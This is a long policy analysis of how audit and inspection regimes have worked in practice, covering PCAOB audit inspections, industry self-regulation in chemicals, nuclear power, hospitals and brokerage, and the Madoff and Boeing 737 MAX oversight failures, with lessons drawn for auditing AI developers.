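The combined rate for the four largest firms (the first four in the table) was 8 percent in 2025, or about 20 of 256 inspected audits. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* gives rates of 12 percent in 2020 and 26 percent in 2022. It seems unlikely that the quality of these firms' audits changed that much that quickly, so some of the change in rates probably came from how strict the inspectors were or which audits they chose.

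*PCAOB Inspection Reports*, by the CAQ, a group that represents audit firms, argues that inspection findings may not be representative of a firm's work or comparable from year to year, and that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the client's accounts were wrong. The group has an interest in playing down bad results, but both points are correct. The engineers who checked auditors in Gujarat measured the pollution again, whereas PCAOB inspectors mostly read the auditor's files. They can see that an auditor skipped a test, but they may not notice that a client fooled an auditor who did every test.

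Kramer doubts that better auditing explains the whole improvement in 2025. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate for the four largest firms would have been 14 or 17 percent. He puts the odds of a drop like the one from 2024 to 2025 happening by chance at 1 in 14,000, based on an AI model's calculation that he checked. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the calculation doesn't show whether audits improved or inspections became more lenient. It is also limited because inspectors don't choose most audits at random.

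The dates of the reports also made Kramer suspicious. A year earlier, the board had dated all four firms' reports the same day. In 2026, it dated Deloitte's and KPMG's May 21, PwC's June 12 and EY's July 22. Kramer thinks some firms may have persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings that the staff had proposed, though he admits this is speculation. Outsiders can't check because the law keeps drafts and appeals confidential, but he notes that audit firms may tell their clients' audit committees what changed.

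EY told Ho and Flook that its result came from a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. BDO and Grant Thornton also improved, which either better auditing or more lenient inspections across the industry could explain. Inspectors were still reporting many problems in some parts of the market. They found faults in 66 percent of the brokerage-firm audits they examined in 2025, down from more than 75 percent the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

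The PCAOB could get better evidence by having one group of reviewers grade old and new audit files without knowing when each file was written. It could also publish how many findings its staff proposed and how many of those the board removed. A body that oversees AI auditors could do both from the start, when no one would yet have past results to defend.

### Political control of the PCAOB

In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, left under pressure that July, and the SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members. Bloomberg Government's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders' Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025) reported that the board cut its 2026 budget to $362.1 million and its members' pay by roughly half. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges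 Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026), the board's disciplinary cases fell sharply to 37 in 2025, most of them completed before Williams left, and its fines fell by half.

Board members disagreed about the cuts. According to the law firm King & Spalding, Christina Ho thought the board had too many staff and pointed out that its budget had grown by about 40 percent from 2022 to 2025. Kara Stein worried about keeping talented people. The planned staff reduction is modest, from 864 to 817 by the end of 2026, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move*. If the bank study is a guide, the effect on inspections will depend more on whether experienced inspectors stay than on the total number of staff.

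The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor. His chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant also used to work for EY, the firm whose deficiency rate fell from 28 to 5 percent. Kramer has no evidence that any of them influenced EY's report, but in September 2026 he noted that neither agency had said whether any of them took part in it. The law requires exactly two of the five board members to be certified public accountants, so the board has some expertise but the profession does not hold a majority.

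Problems have also arisen when PCAOB staff moved to audit firms. In 2019, KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, partly because former PCAOB staff it had recruited helped it get confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. The firm used the lists to improve its files on those audits before the inspections. The bank study found no sign that such moves made examiners lenient, but it wouldn't have detected leaks like these.

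PCAOB Chairman Logothetis wants inspections to focus more on each audit firm's system of quality control. In a June 2026 speech, *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, he said that reading a limited set of files doesn't give a complete view of how a firm works. He cited cases in which growth or weak management had led to bad audits across a firm. He also promised that inspectors would still read individual files and that inspection reports would not become less transparent.

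Other changes could weaken the new approach. Days after the speech, the board proposed dropping a requirement that the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control (Corso, 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). On November 2, the SEC approved amendments to the quality control rule, which Vien, in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*, describes as the foundation of the new inspections.

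The board has also reorganized its enforcement staff. *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026) lists five specialized units that the board announced in November, including the Super Intelligence Unit.

The new approach will change how many files inspectors read and how they choose them, so future deficiency rates may not be comparable with earlier ones. This will make it harder to tell whether the new leadership has made inspections more lenient.

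## Observational studies of industry associations that inspect their members

Before Congress created the PCAOB, audit firms mostly reviewed each other's work. Several other American industries still fund the bodies that inspect them. Researchers have studied four of them: the chemical industry's Responsible Care program; the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO); the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals; and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers.

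| | Responsible Care | INPO | Joint Commission | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who governs it | Chemical executives | Nuclear plant operators | Mostly medical and hospital representatives | Industry and public members, with a public majority |
| How it inspects | Companies graded themselves; since 2005, outside certifiers | Visits by its staff and engineers from other plants | Unannounced visits every 18 to 36 months | Its own examiners, at least every four years |
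| What it publishes | Mainly industry-wide results | No plant ratings | Whether a hospital is accredited | Disciplinary records of firms and brokers |
| What it can impose | Expulsion | Bad ratings, which raise insurance costs | Loss of accreditation | Fines, suspensions and bans |
| Public authority behind it | None dedicated to it | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Medicare's administrators | SEC |

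### Chemical companies grade themselves

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, and most people didn't distinguish one company from another. In 1989, the industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care and required every member to take part. Jennifer Nash points out that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

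The program's codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste just by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a member but had never done so when King and Lenox evaluated the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* in 2000.

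King and Lenox used a federal record of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, which belonged to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. In 1990, 130 of these companies were members. The researchers measured a company's improvement in four steps:

1. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol.
2. They predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and from other plants in the same branch of the industry that year.
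3. They subtracted the prediction from the plant's actual emissions, then averaged the results across the company's plants, giving more weight to larger ones.
4. They compared this average with the next year's. A fall counted as an improvement.

Suppose a plant emits 14 units when similar plants emit 10, so it scores 4. The next year it emits 11 and similar plants emit 9, so its score falls to 2. The plant has improved by 2 units relative to its industry.

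By this measure, members improved about a tenth of a standard deviation a year more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, but that comparison had little data because few companies had joined or left the program. After 1990, non-members' emissions fell about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, while members' emissions fell only about 2 points faster. One possible reason is that the program drew activists' attention to companies that hadn't joined.

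Companies that polluted more than similar ones were also more likely to join. They may have wanted help from cleaner companies or a better reputation. King and Lenox admit that members may have reported their emissions more fully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the program's effect from existing differences between companies that joined and those that didn't. Their method used pressures to join that arose at a company's other plants. For example, local politics in New Jersey might lead a company to join, which would make its Louisiana plant a member without directly changing how much that plant polluted. After accounting for plant size, they found no reduction in pollution. In some versions of the analysis, members' toxic air pollution was 7 to 9 percent higher.

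The program may have worked better against accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69 percent reduction. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave an estimate of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both methods found fewer accidents, but the true effect is very uncertain.

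An explosion makes the news and hurts every chemical company, but routine emissions seldom do, so members may have had more reason to help each other prevent accidents than to cut emissions. The program also seems to have protected members from the effects of each other's accidents. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one company did less harm to others after the program began, but a program can achieve this by improving the industry's image without making its plants cleaner.

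### Adding outside certification

By 2002, laws covered 75 percent of the program's original activities, up from 13 percent in 1988, and outsiders could no longer tell much about a company from its membership. The association therefore began to require certification by independent auditing firms. It launched the system in 2005 and gave members until the end of 2007 to complete their audits.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

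One reason may be that the standard doesn't limit how much a company may pollute. In a 2013 draft of the emissions study, Vidovic and colleagues explain that auditors visit a company's headquarters and some of its plants, and that certification has to be renewed every three years. The auditors confirm that the company has a system for setting and reviewing goals. An AI developer could pass a similar audit by showing that it has a risk committee and a testing procedure, even if the tests were poor.

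The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 plants undergo outside audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 percent since 2017. It does not compare members with non-members, so the audits may have had nothing to do with the reduction.

### Nuclear operators inspect each other

American nuclear operators founded INPO in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. They feared that another accident at any plant could turn the government or the public against all of them. Joseph Rees, a political scientist, called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

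About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other companies spends roughly two weeks at a plant and then rates it from 1 (best) to 5. INPO keeps the ratings confidential, but the chief executives learn at a private meeting how their plants compare. A bad rating also costs money, because the operators' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when setting premiums.

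King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown its assessment of a member to the NRC, the federal regulator. The NRC then did its own inspection and, in one case, ordered the plant to shut down. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and his account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why INPO needed the regulator's backing. INPO had criticized the plant's management for years, with little result. In 1987, the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's leaders a scathing letter, and the chief executive and president soon left.

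Drawing mainly on interviews and documents, Rees considered INPO highly successful. In 1996, the economists Paul David, Roland Maude-Griffin and Geoffrey Rothwell found that the risk of unplanned shutdowns at American reactors had fallen since Three Mile Island.

It is hard to tell how much of this was due to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident and operators were gaining experience. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that a program that almost every company joins at once is hard to evaluate, because it leaves few non-members for comparison. If researchers had access to INPO's ratings, they could check whether the ratings predict later problems.

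Secrecy may make operators more open with inspectors. In 1992, a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily, partly because disclosure might stop INPO from sharing future ones. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from noticing what INPO misses. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, acid ate almost all the way through part of the reactor's lid. Neither INPO nor the NRC caught the damage before workers found it in 2002.

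### Hospital accreditation

American hospitals must pass an inspection to receive money from Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people. They can pay a private accreditor to inspect them or have a state agency do it. About three-quarters choose an accreditor, usually the Joint Commission, a nonprofit that doctors' and hospital associations set up in 1951.

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies inspected. It used data on 4.2 million admissions of patients aged 65 or over in 2014, covering 15 common medical conditions and six kinds of surgery, and separate patient surveys.

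| Outcome | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical patients | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgical patients | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical patients | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical patients | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings met the study's threshold for statistical significance, and each favored a different group of hospitals. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those that used other accreditors.

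Hospitals choose their inspector, so accredited and state-inspected hospitals differ. State-inspected hospitals were smaller and more often rural, and they treated only 4 percent of the patients. Lam and colleagues compared hospitals in the same region and adjusted for the patients' age, sex, poverty and other illnesses, and for the hospital's size and type. But accredited hospitals may have more money, which would make accreditation look better than it is. They may also treat sicker patients than the records show, which would make accreditation look worse than it is.

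Both groups also had to meet Medicare's minimum requirements, so the study compares two kinds of inspection and can't show whether inspection helps. Pellegrini (2019) objected in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus* that researchers should measure the outcomes accreditation is meant to improve. He wrote in the bulletin of the American College of Surgeons, one of the Joint Commission's founders, but the objection is reasonable because many things besides inspection affect whether a patient dies.

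Other studies are more favorable. The review *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* counted 15 studies that found better outcomes for patients and five that found no effect. But some of those 15 compared hospitals by how closely they complied with the standards, and well-run hospitals would probably have both better compliance and better survival.

*Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) avoided this problem by comparing each hospital with itself. Patients admitted during Joint Commission inspections were less likely to die within 30 days than those admitted in the three weeks before or after. Staff seem to have been more careful during the inspections, but the improvement did not last after the inspectors left.

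### Backchecks of hospital accreditors

State agencies also reinspect some accredited hospitals, much as the engineering colleges reinspected factories in Gujarat. *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals* (2004), a GAO report to Congress about the agency that runs Medicare, examined the results. According to American Medical News (2004), state inspectors found serious problems at 157 of 500 accredited hospitals, and the Joint Commission had missed problems at 123 of those. Fierce Healthcare's *Congressional leaders concerned with lax federal oversight of accrediting organizations* reports that, years later, members of Congress complained that accreditors had failed to report 39 percent of the serious deficiencies that states then found.

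Some of these problems may have arisen between the two visits, and the figures leave out any problems the accreditor found and the state missed. Even so, the figures are better evidence of audit quality than death rates, because both inspectors looked for the same kinds of problem in the same hospital.

CMS has struggled to maintain these checks. GAO recommended a better measure of what accreditors miss, but later closed the recommendation because CMS said it lacked the money. CMS also ran a pilot in which observers watched accreditors at work and scored their skill, which could reveal a careless inspection even at a hospital with no problems. CMS reported that it observed 30 inspections in the 2019 fiscal year and put the pilot on hold that August. Accreditors also advise hospitals on how to prepare for inspections. GAO's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations*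 (2026) reviewed a new federal rule that addresses such conflicts of interest.

### Stockbrokers and FINRA

FINRA is a private nonprofit that oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms. Almost every firm that sells securities to the public has to join, and member fees fund most of its work. The SEC approves its rules, inspects it and hears appeals against its penalties. FINRA can ban a broker from the industry, so it has much more power over its members than the chemical association had.

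FINRA also publishes brokers' disciplinary records, which let researchers study the industry it oversees. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru reported in 2019 that about 7 percent of financial advisers had a record of misconduct, such as selling unsuitable investments. About half lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 percent of those found work at another firm within a year. Past offenders were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

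These results suggest that FINRA leaves many risky people in the industry, even though it has the information to identify them. In 2015, two of its own economists, Hammad Qureshi and Jonathan Sokobin, found that the 20 percent of brokers whose records looked riskiest accounted for more than half of the cases in which investors were harmed. The published records are also incomplete, because brokers can ask arbitrators to erase complaints. Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob found in 2021 that brokers who had succeeded in getting complaints erased were about three times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. FINRA has since tightened the rules on erasing complaints.

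This evidence doesn't show whether a government agency would do better, because there are no similar brokers outside FINRA's reach to compare with. A stricter inspector would also uncover more misconduct, which would make its industry look worse. FINRA's predecessor inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without exposing his fraud, but the SEC missed it too.

### When association inspections work

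In an article for the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King argued that effective programs need pressure from government or activists and an impartial check on whether members comply. King and Lenox had earlier suggested that "informed outsiders" should impose the penalties. The four cases mostly support this, with some additions:

- **A public authority can act on what the inspectors find.** INPO's criticism had more effect when the NRC could close a plant. Responsible Care had no equivalent, and adding private certifiers made no measurable difference.
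- **Leaving is expensive.** A nuclear operator needs insurance, a hospital needs Medicare's money and a brokerage firm can hardly operate outside FINRA. A chemical company could leave its association and keep making chemicals.
- **Somebody outside the association measures results.** Public emissions data revealed that Responsible Care's members weren't improving faster than other companies, and state reinspections revealed what hospital accreditors missed.
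- **Members lose more from each other's failures than they gain from competing on safety.** This was probably truer of nuclear accidents than of chemical pollution.

Four cases are too few to test this list of conditions, and INPO's success is the least certain of the results it is based on. Responsible Care may also have reduced accidents without the backing of a public authority. The conditions may make good inspection possible, but they don't guarantee it. The hospital and brokerage cases met most of them, and inspectors still missed serious problems or left repeat offenders in business.

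### Six rival AI companies

AI developers have a shared reputation to protect, and because there are few of them, they can more easily notice when one does less than its share. But if an association had six members paying equal fees, expelling one would cost it a sixth of its budget. The association would also lose access to that company's models, while the company could continue to sell them.

Companies could leave an association set up under the White House accord with little penalty, because the accord is voluntary. To discourage them from leaving, the government could require membership for federal contracts, or insurers could require it as they do for nuclear plants. The association's inspectors would also need to be able to report serious findings to an agency with the power to stop a release.

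Peer visits would be harder for an AI association to copy. When INPO was founded, most nuclear operators were local monopolies with regulated prices, so an engineer could visit another company's plant without learning much that would help a competitor. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic could see training methods that would be very valuable to OpenAI. The association would probably have to hire permanent inspectors and restrict where they could work afterwards, and it would lose some of the current knowledge that INPO gets from visiting engineers.

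Competition does not necessarily make an industry less safe. About half of America's nuclear reactors moved to companies that sold power in competitive markets, and the economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that their safety had not deteriorated. A shutdown costs a reactor's owner a lot of revenue, so safety and profit often go together. An AI developer, by contrast, may lose revenue if it delays a model to fix a problem that customers would never notice.

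AI also has no equivalent of the toxic emissions record. Without a public count of serious incidents, collected the same way at every company, outsiders could not tell whether an association's reports of steady progress were true.

### Antitrust and smaller companies

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. If six AI companies agreed that none would release a model until the others' inspectors approved it, a court might treat this as an agreement to limit supply. King and Lenox cite antitrust risk as one reason the chemical association could do little to punish its members. FINRA has more protection from antitrust claims because the SEC closely supervises it, and a proposed AI standards body would probably need similar supervision.

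Courts have also limited what a private body can do without the government. In 2024, a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI association that wanted to stop a dangerous release within hours might therefore need a public official to give the order.

An association can use safety rules to keep competitors out. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its model electrical code. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the antitrust laws applied, but a small company may not survive the years it takes to win such a case. Large AI developers could similarly write a standard that only companies with large security teams could meet, or ban the publication of model weights when their own businesses don't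 depend on publishing them.

Inspection fees can also unintentionally exclude companies. An American hospital that doesn't want to pay an accreditor can ask a state agency to inspect it instead. A similar public option would let a small AI developer avoid a body run by its largest competitors. But as Countrywide's change of supervisor showed, companies that can choose their inspector may go to the more lenient one. Both inspectors would therefore need to apply the same standard and face the same backchecks.

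## Case studies from finance, aviation and other high-risk industries

Bernard Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, in which a fraudster pays earlier investors with money from later ones. A private accountant, a government agency and the brokerage industry's own regulator were all supposed to check his firm, but none of them exposed the fraud. Madoff confessed in December 2008, after clients tried to withdraw more money than he had.

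### The accountant

Madoff had two businesses. One was a real, well-known firm that bought and sold shares for other brokers. The other managed money for wealthy clients and for feeder funds, which collected money from investors and passed it to him. He invented the trades he reported to these clients, claiming that he bought shares in large companies and limited losses with options, which are contracts that fix a future price. According to FINRA (2009), investors lost an estimated $64 billion, but much of that was fictional profit. They had paid in roughly $20 billion more than they took out.

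David Friehling, the only working auditor at a tiny firm outside New York City, was responsible for auditing Madoff's annual accounts. The SEC alleged in 2009 that he had done hardly any auditing and that he and his family had money invested with Madoff. For years he told the profession's peer-review program that his firm did no audits, so nobody reviewed his work. He pleaded guilty to fraud, though prosecutors did not accuse him of knowing about the Ponzi scheme.

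Friehling, Madoff's auditor, had few other clients to lose if he was caught doing a bad audit, so in DeAngelo's terms he had almost no collateral bond. The PCAOB didn't inspect him either, because its inspections did not then cover auditors of privately owned brokers. Congress gave it authority over those auditors in 2010.

### The SEC

The SEC had many more chances to find the fraud. Its Inspector General summarized his investigation for the Senate in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009). From 1992 to 2008, the agency received six substantive complaints about Madoff. The most detailed came from Harry Markopolos, a Boston financial analyst, who sent three versions between 2000 and 2005. The last listed about 30 warning signs, including returns that were too steady and more options trading than seemed possible.

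The SEC carried out three examinations and two investigations, but it never confirmed Madoff's trades with an independent third party. It came close several times:

- In 1992, examiners wanted records from the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which tracks who holds which shares. They got the records from Madoff instead of from DTC.
- In late 2003, a team in Washington drafted a letter asking FINRA's predecessor for trading data. It never sent the letter because reviewing the reply would have taken too long.
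- In 2005, a New York team asked a bank about Madoff's trades. The bank replied that there had been no recent activity in his account and mentioned an affiliate in Britain. The team didn't contact the affiliate.
- In an investigation that began in 2006, lawyers learned that Madoff had held no options on a date they asked about, and took it no further. Madoff also gave them his DTC account number. According to Insurance Journal (2009), he thought it was "game over" and was astonished when nobody followed up.

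For the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), a consulting firm did the check that the examiners had skipped. It compared Madoff's paperwork with the Depository Trust Company's records of shares in 14 large companies on one day in January 2005. The paperwork showed 35,682,300 shares for a single feeder fund, while the depository's records showed 90,200 for his entire firm. The check would have been harder on days when Madoff claimed to hold only government debt, because he could have said that a foreign institution held it for him.

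The SEC had the legal power to request trading data that the feeder funds and their auditors had no right to see, but it lacked the skill to recognize that it needed the data. Neither examination team included anyone experienced in verifying investment returns. One supervisor had his team look for front-running (trading ahead of customers' orders) because that was "the area of expertise for my crew", according to Cooley's *Inspector General Concludes Madoff Investigation Bungled and Bungled and Bungled and Bungled*.

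The agency also managed the work badly. Its Washington and New York offices both had open examinations of Madoff, but neither knew about the other's until Madoff told the New York team in May 2005. By then, managers had moved the Washington team to a review of mutual funds, and it never finished its Madoff examination. The New York team feared legal liability if it contacted the feeder funds.

Kotz found no evidence that money, friendship or pressure from senior officials had influenced the examiners. One SEC official dated and later married Madoff's niece, but Kotz found no sign that the relationship affected the work. The SEC therefore seems to have failed at the first part of audit quality, which is finding the problem. Its examiners had no fees to lose, yet they accepted implausible answers from Madoff. Several private investors studied the same warning signs and decided not to invest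 with him, although they had no legal power to demand documents.

The SEC's examinations of Madoff may even have made his fraud larger. He told hesitant clients that the SEC had examined him, and some found this reassuring. A careless AI audit could do similar harm if customers took it as a reason to trust a dangerous product.

### FINRA

FINRA and its predecessor examined Madoff's trading firm at least every other year for 20 years, according to FINRA's *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*. The examiners mostly looked at the firm's finances, staff supervision and controls. The fraud was in Madoff's advisory business, which FINRA had no authority to examine because it did not regulate investment advisers.

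Madoff also hid that business from FINRA. He kept it on a separate floor with separate bank accounts, and told FINRA that his firm had no customer accounts. After the SEC made him register as an adviser in 2006, he had to describe the business in a database that FINRA ran for the SEC. But FINRA's examiners had no direct access to his entries, so they didn't notice the contradiction.

FINRA's review found no evidence that anyone had sent it a tip about Madoff's scheme. Its examiners saw large, regular payments from Madoff to a related firm that brought him investors, and commissions from his London affiliate, but did not pursue either. The review criticized FINRA's "virtual total reliance" on data from the companies it inspects and recommended that FINRA check some of it against outside sources such as banks.

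The review also recommended that Congress give FINRA authority over investment advisers. FINRA board members wrote the review, so they had a reason to blame the limits of FINRA's authority. Their findings on another Ponzi scheme suggest that more authority would not have been enough. Between 2003 and 2005, FINRA's predecessor received credible warnings from at least five sources about certificates of deposit sold by Allen Stanford's firm, including a five-page letter in which the SEC called the certificates a possible fraud. Staff in Dallas cut their investigation short because they weren't sure the certificates counted as securities, and fined the firm $10,000 for its advertising. Customers held about $1.5 billion of the certificates in October 2004 and about $7.2 billion when the SEC shut the program down in 2009.

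In 1992, SEC examiners got Depository Trust Company (DTC) records from Bernard Madoff instead of from DTC itself. An AI auditor could make the same mistake by relying on records that the developer selects. If a developer reports how much computing power it used to train a model, the auditor could compare the claim with the cloud provider's records. To check who copied a model's weights, the auditor could take the logs directly from the system that creates them. For many claims about a model's behavior, no outside party holds such records, so auditors would have to test the behavior themselves.

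### How Boeing checked the 737 MAX for the government

In aviation, the government let the manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every new American airliner, but it has delegated part of this work for decades. It used to appoint individual engineers at manufacturers, and these engineers reported to the agency. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose and managed the employees who acted for the FAA. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw around 1,500 of these Boeing employees.

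Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a new Airbus. The company wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the plane without training in a simulator, and promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required such training. The MAX had larger engines, which could push its nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically and relied on one sensor at a time.

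Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The software repeatedly pushed each plane's nose down, and both crashed, killing 346 people.

In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and allowed it to move the tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The Transportation Department's Inspector General reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who set training requirements did not. The training officials had agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

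Boeing also had evidence that pilots might not react in time if MCAS activated by mistake. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to such an activation and judged the result catastrophic. The House Transportation Committee found that at least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, and found no record that any of them told the agency.

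Those employees depended on Boeing for their salaries and careers. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. Meanwhile, according to the Inspector General, the FAA went from delegating 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing to delegating 79 of 91 by November 2016.

### What the inquiries concluded

A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments and knew too little about the system to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. The House committee was harsher in 2020, blaming Boeing for concealing information and the FAA for weak oversight. It also described cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favor.

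The FAA was also slow to act on a problem it had found. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing didn't fix MCAS. The agency warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

In January 2020, a committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary found the certification system effective and recommended improving delegation rather than ending it. The committee had a reasonable case, since American airlines had gone almost a decade without a major fatal crash when the MAX accidents happened. The FAA's acting head had also told the Senate in 2019 that his agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the certification work itself.

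Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. A jury acquitted the only pilot who stood trial.

A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to give the FAA more information about systems that could cause a crash, and requires the agency to review new and unusual critical features before delegating work on them. The FAA also approves the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and the law bans managers from interfering with them. An expert panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced, but not eliminated, its managers' opportunities to retaliate against these employees.

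A month before that report, a panel blew off a MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's poor control of its factory work and said weak FAA surveillance had contributed. The accident shows that the FAA still missed serious problems at a company it was watching closely. It doesn't show that the 2020 law failed, because the fault was in manufacturing, not design.

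A developer could change an AI model after an outside test, as Boeing changed MCAS after describing it to the FAA. An agency that relied on the developer to judge which changes mattered might learn of an important one only after an accident. The agency could reduce that risk by reading the developer's change records itself, but it would need staff who understood them.

### Nine auditing regimes compared

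The Madoff and Boeing cases are individual failures, so they can't show which auditing arrangement usually suits which industry. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, eight American and one European, to work out who should audit advanced AI.

An audit can be divided into three steps: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. For a test of whether a model knows how to make a weapon, these steps would be writing the questions, running them on the model and deciding whether the score shows that the model is dangerous. Different organizations can do each step. For radio devices, American regulators set the rules and check the testers, while private firms test the devices and judge the results.

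The researchers score each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on seven factors, using a rough measure for each:

- **Harm to outsiders:** the likelihood and impact of a related accident in Britain's National Risk Register.
- **Uncertainty about risks:** the length of the industry's technical standards and the share still being written.
- **Cost of verification:** how invasive the tests are, from a simulation to an experiment in real use.
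- **Sensitivity of information:** how strictly the government restricts access to it.
- **Specialized skill:** the salary of a comparable professional.
- **Market concentration:** a standard index based on companies' market shares.
- **Public attention:** the number of Google News results about the industry's risks.

The first four make up what Stein and colleagues call criticality. They also ranked the regimes by how much public bodies take part in the audits:

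| Regime | Average score on all factors | Rank for public involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 | 1 |
| Aircraft certification | 2.43 | 2 |
| Medical software | 2.29 | 3 |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.00 | 4 |
| Cybersecurity of defense contractors | 1.86 | 5 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.86 | 6 |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | 7 |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | 8 |
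| Credit ratings | 1.50 | 9 |

The two rankings are almost the same, which suggests that governments get more involved when audits are more critical and a few companies dominate the market. But the comparison covers only nine cases, and the researchers admit that their cutoffs are somewhat arbitrary. Some of the measures are also poor. Credit ratings score low for harm to outsiders because the score is based on a technical failure at a large bank, even though inflated ratings helped cause the 2008 financial crisis.

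### Who should check which part of an AI company

Stein and colleagues turn the comparison into a three-step decision:

1. Ask how critical the audit is. If it's critical, a public body or an auditor that a public body appoints should do it. An auditor chosen by the company is acceptable only when people understand the risks well and the tests are standardized.
2. Ask who has the staff, skill and access, or could build them efficiently. If there are many audits and they don't require sensitive information, private auditors can do more of the work.
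3. Choose the type of auditor whose strengths match the answers.

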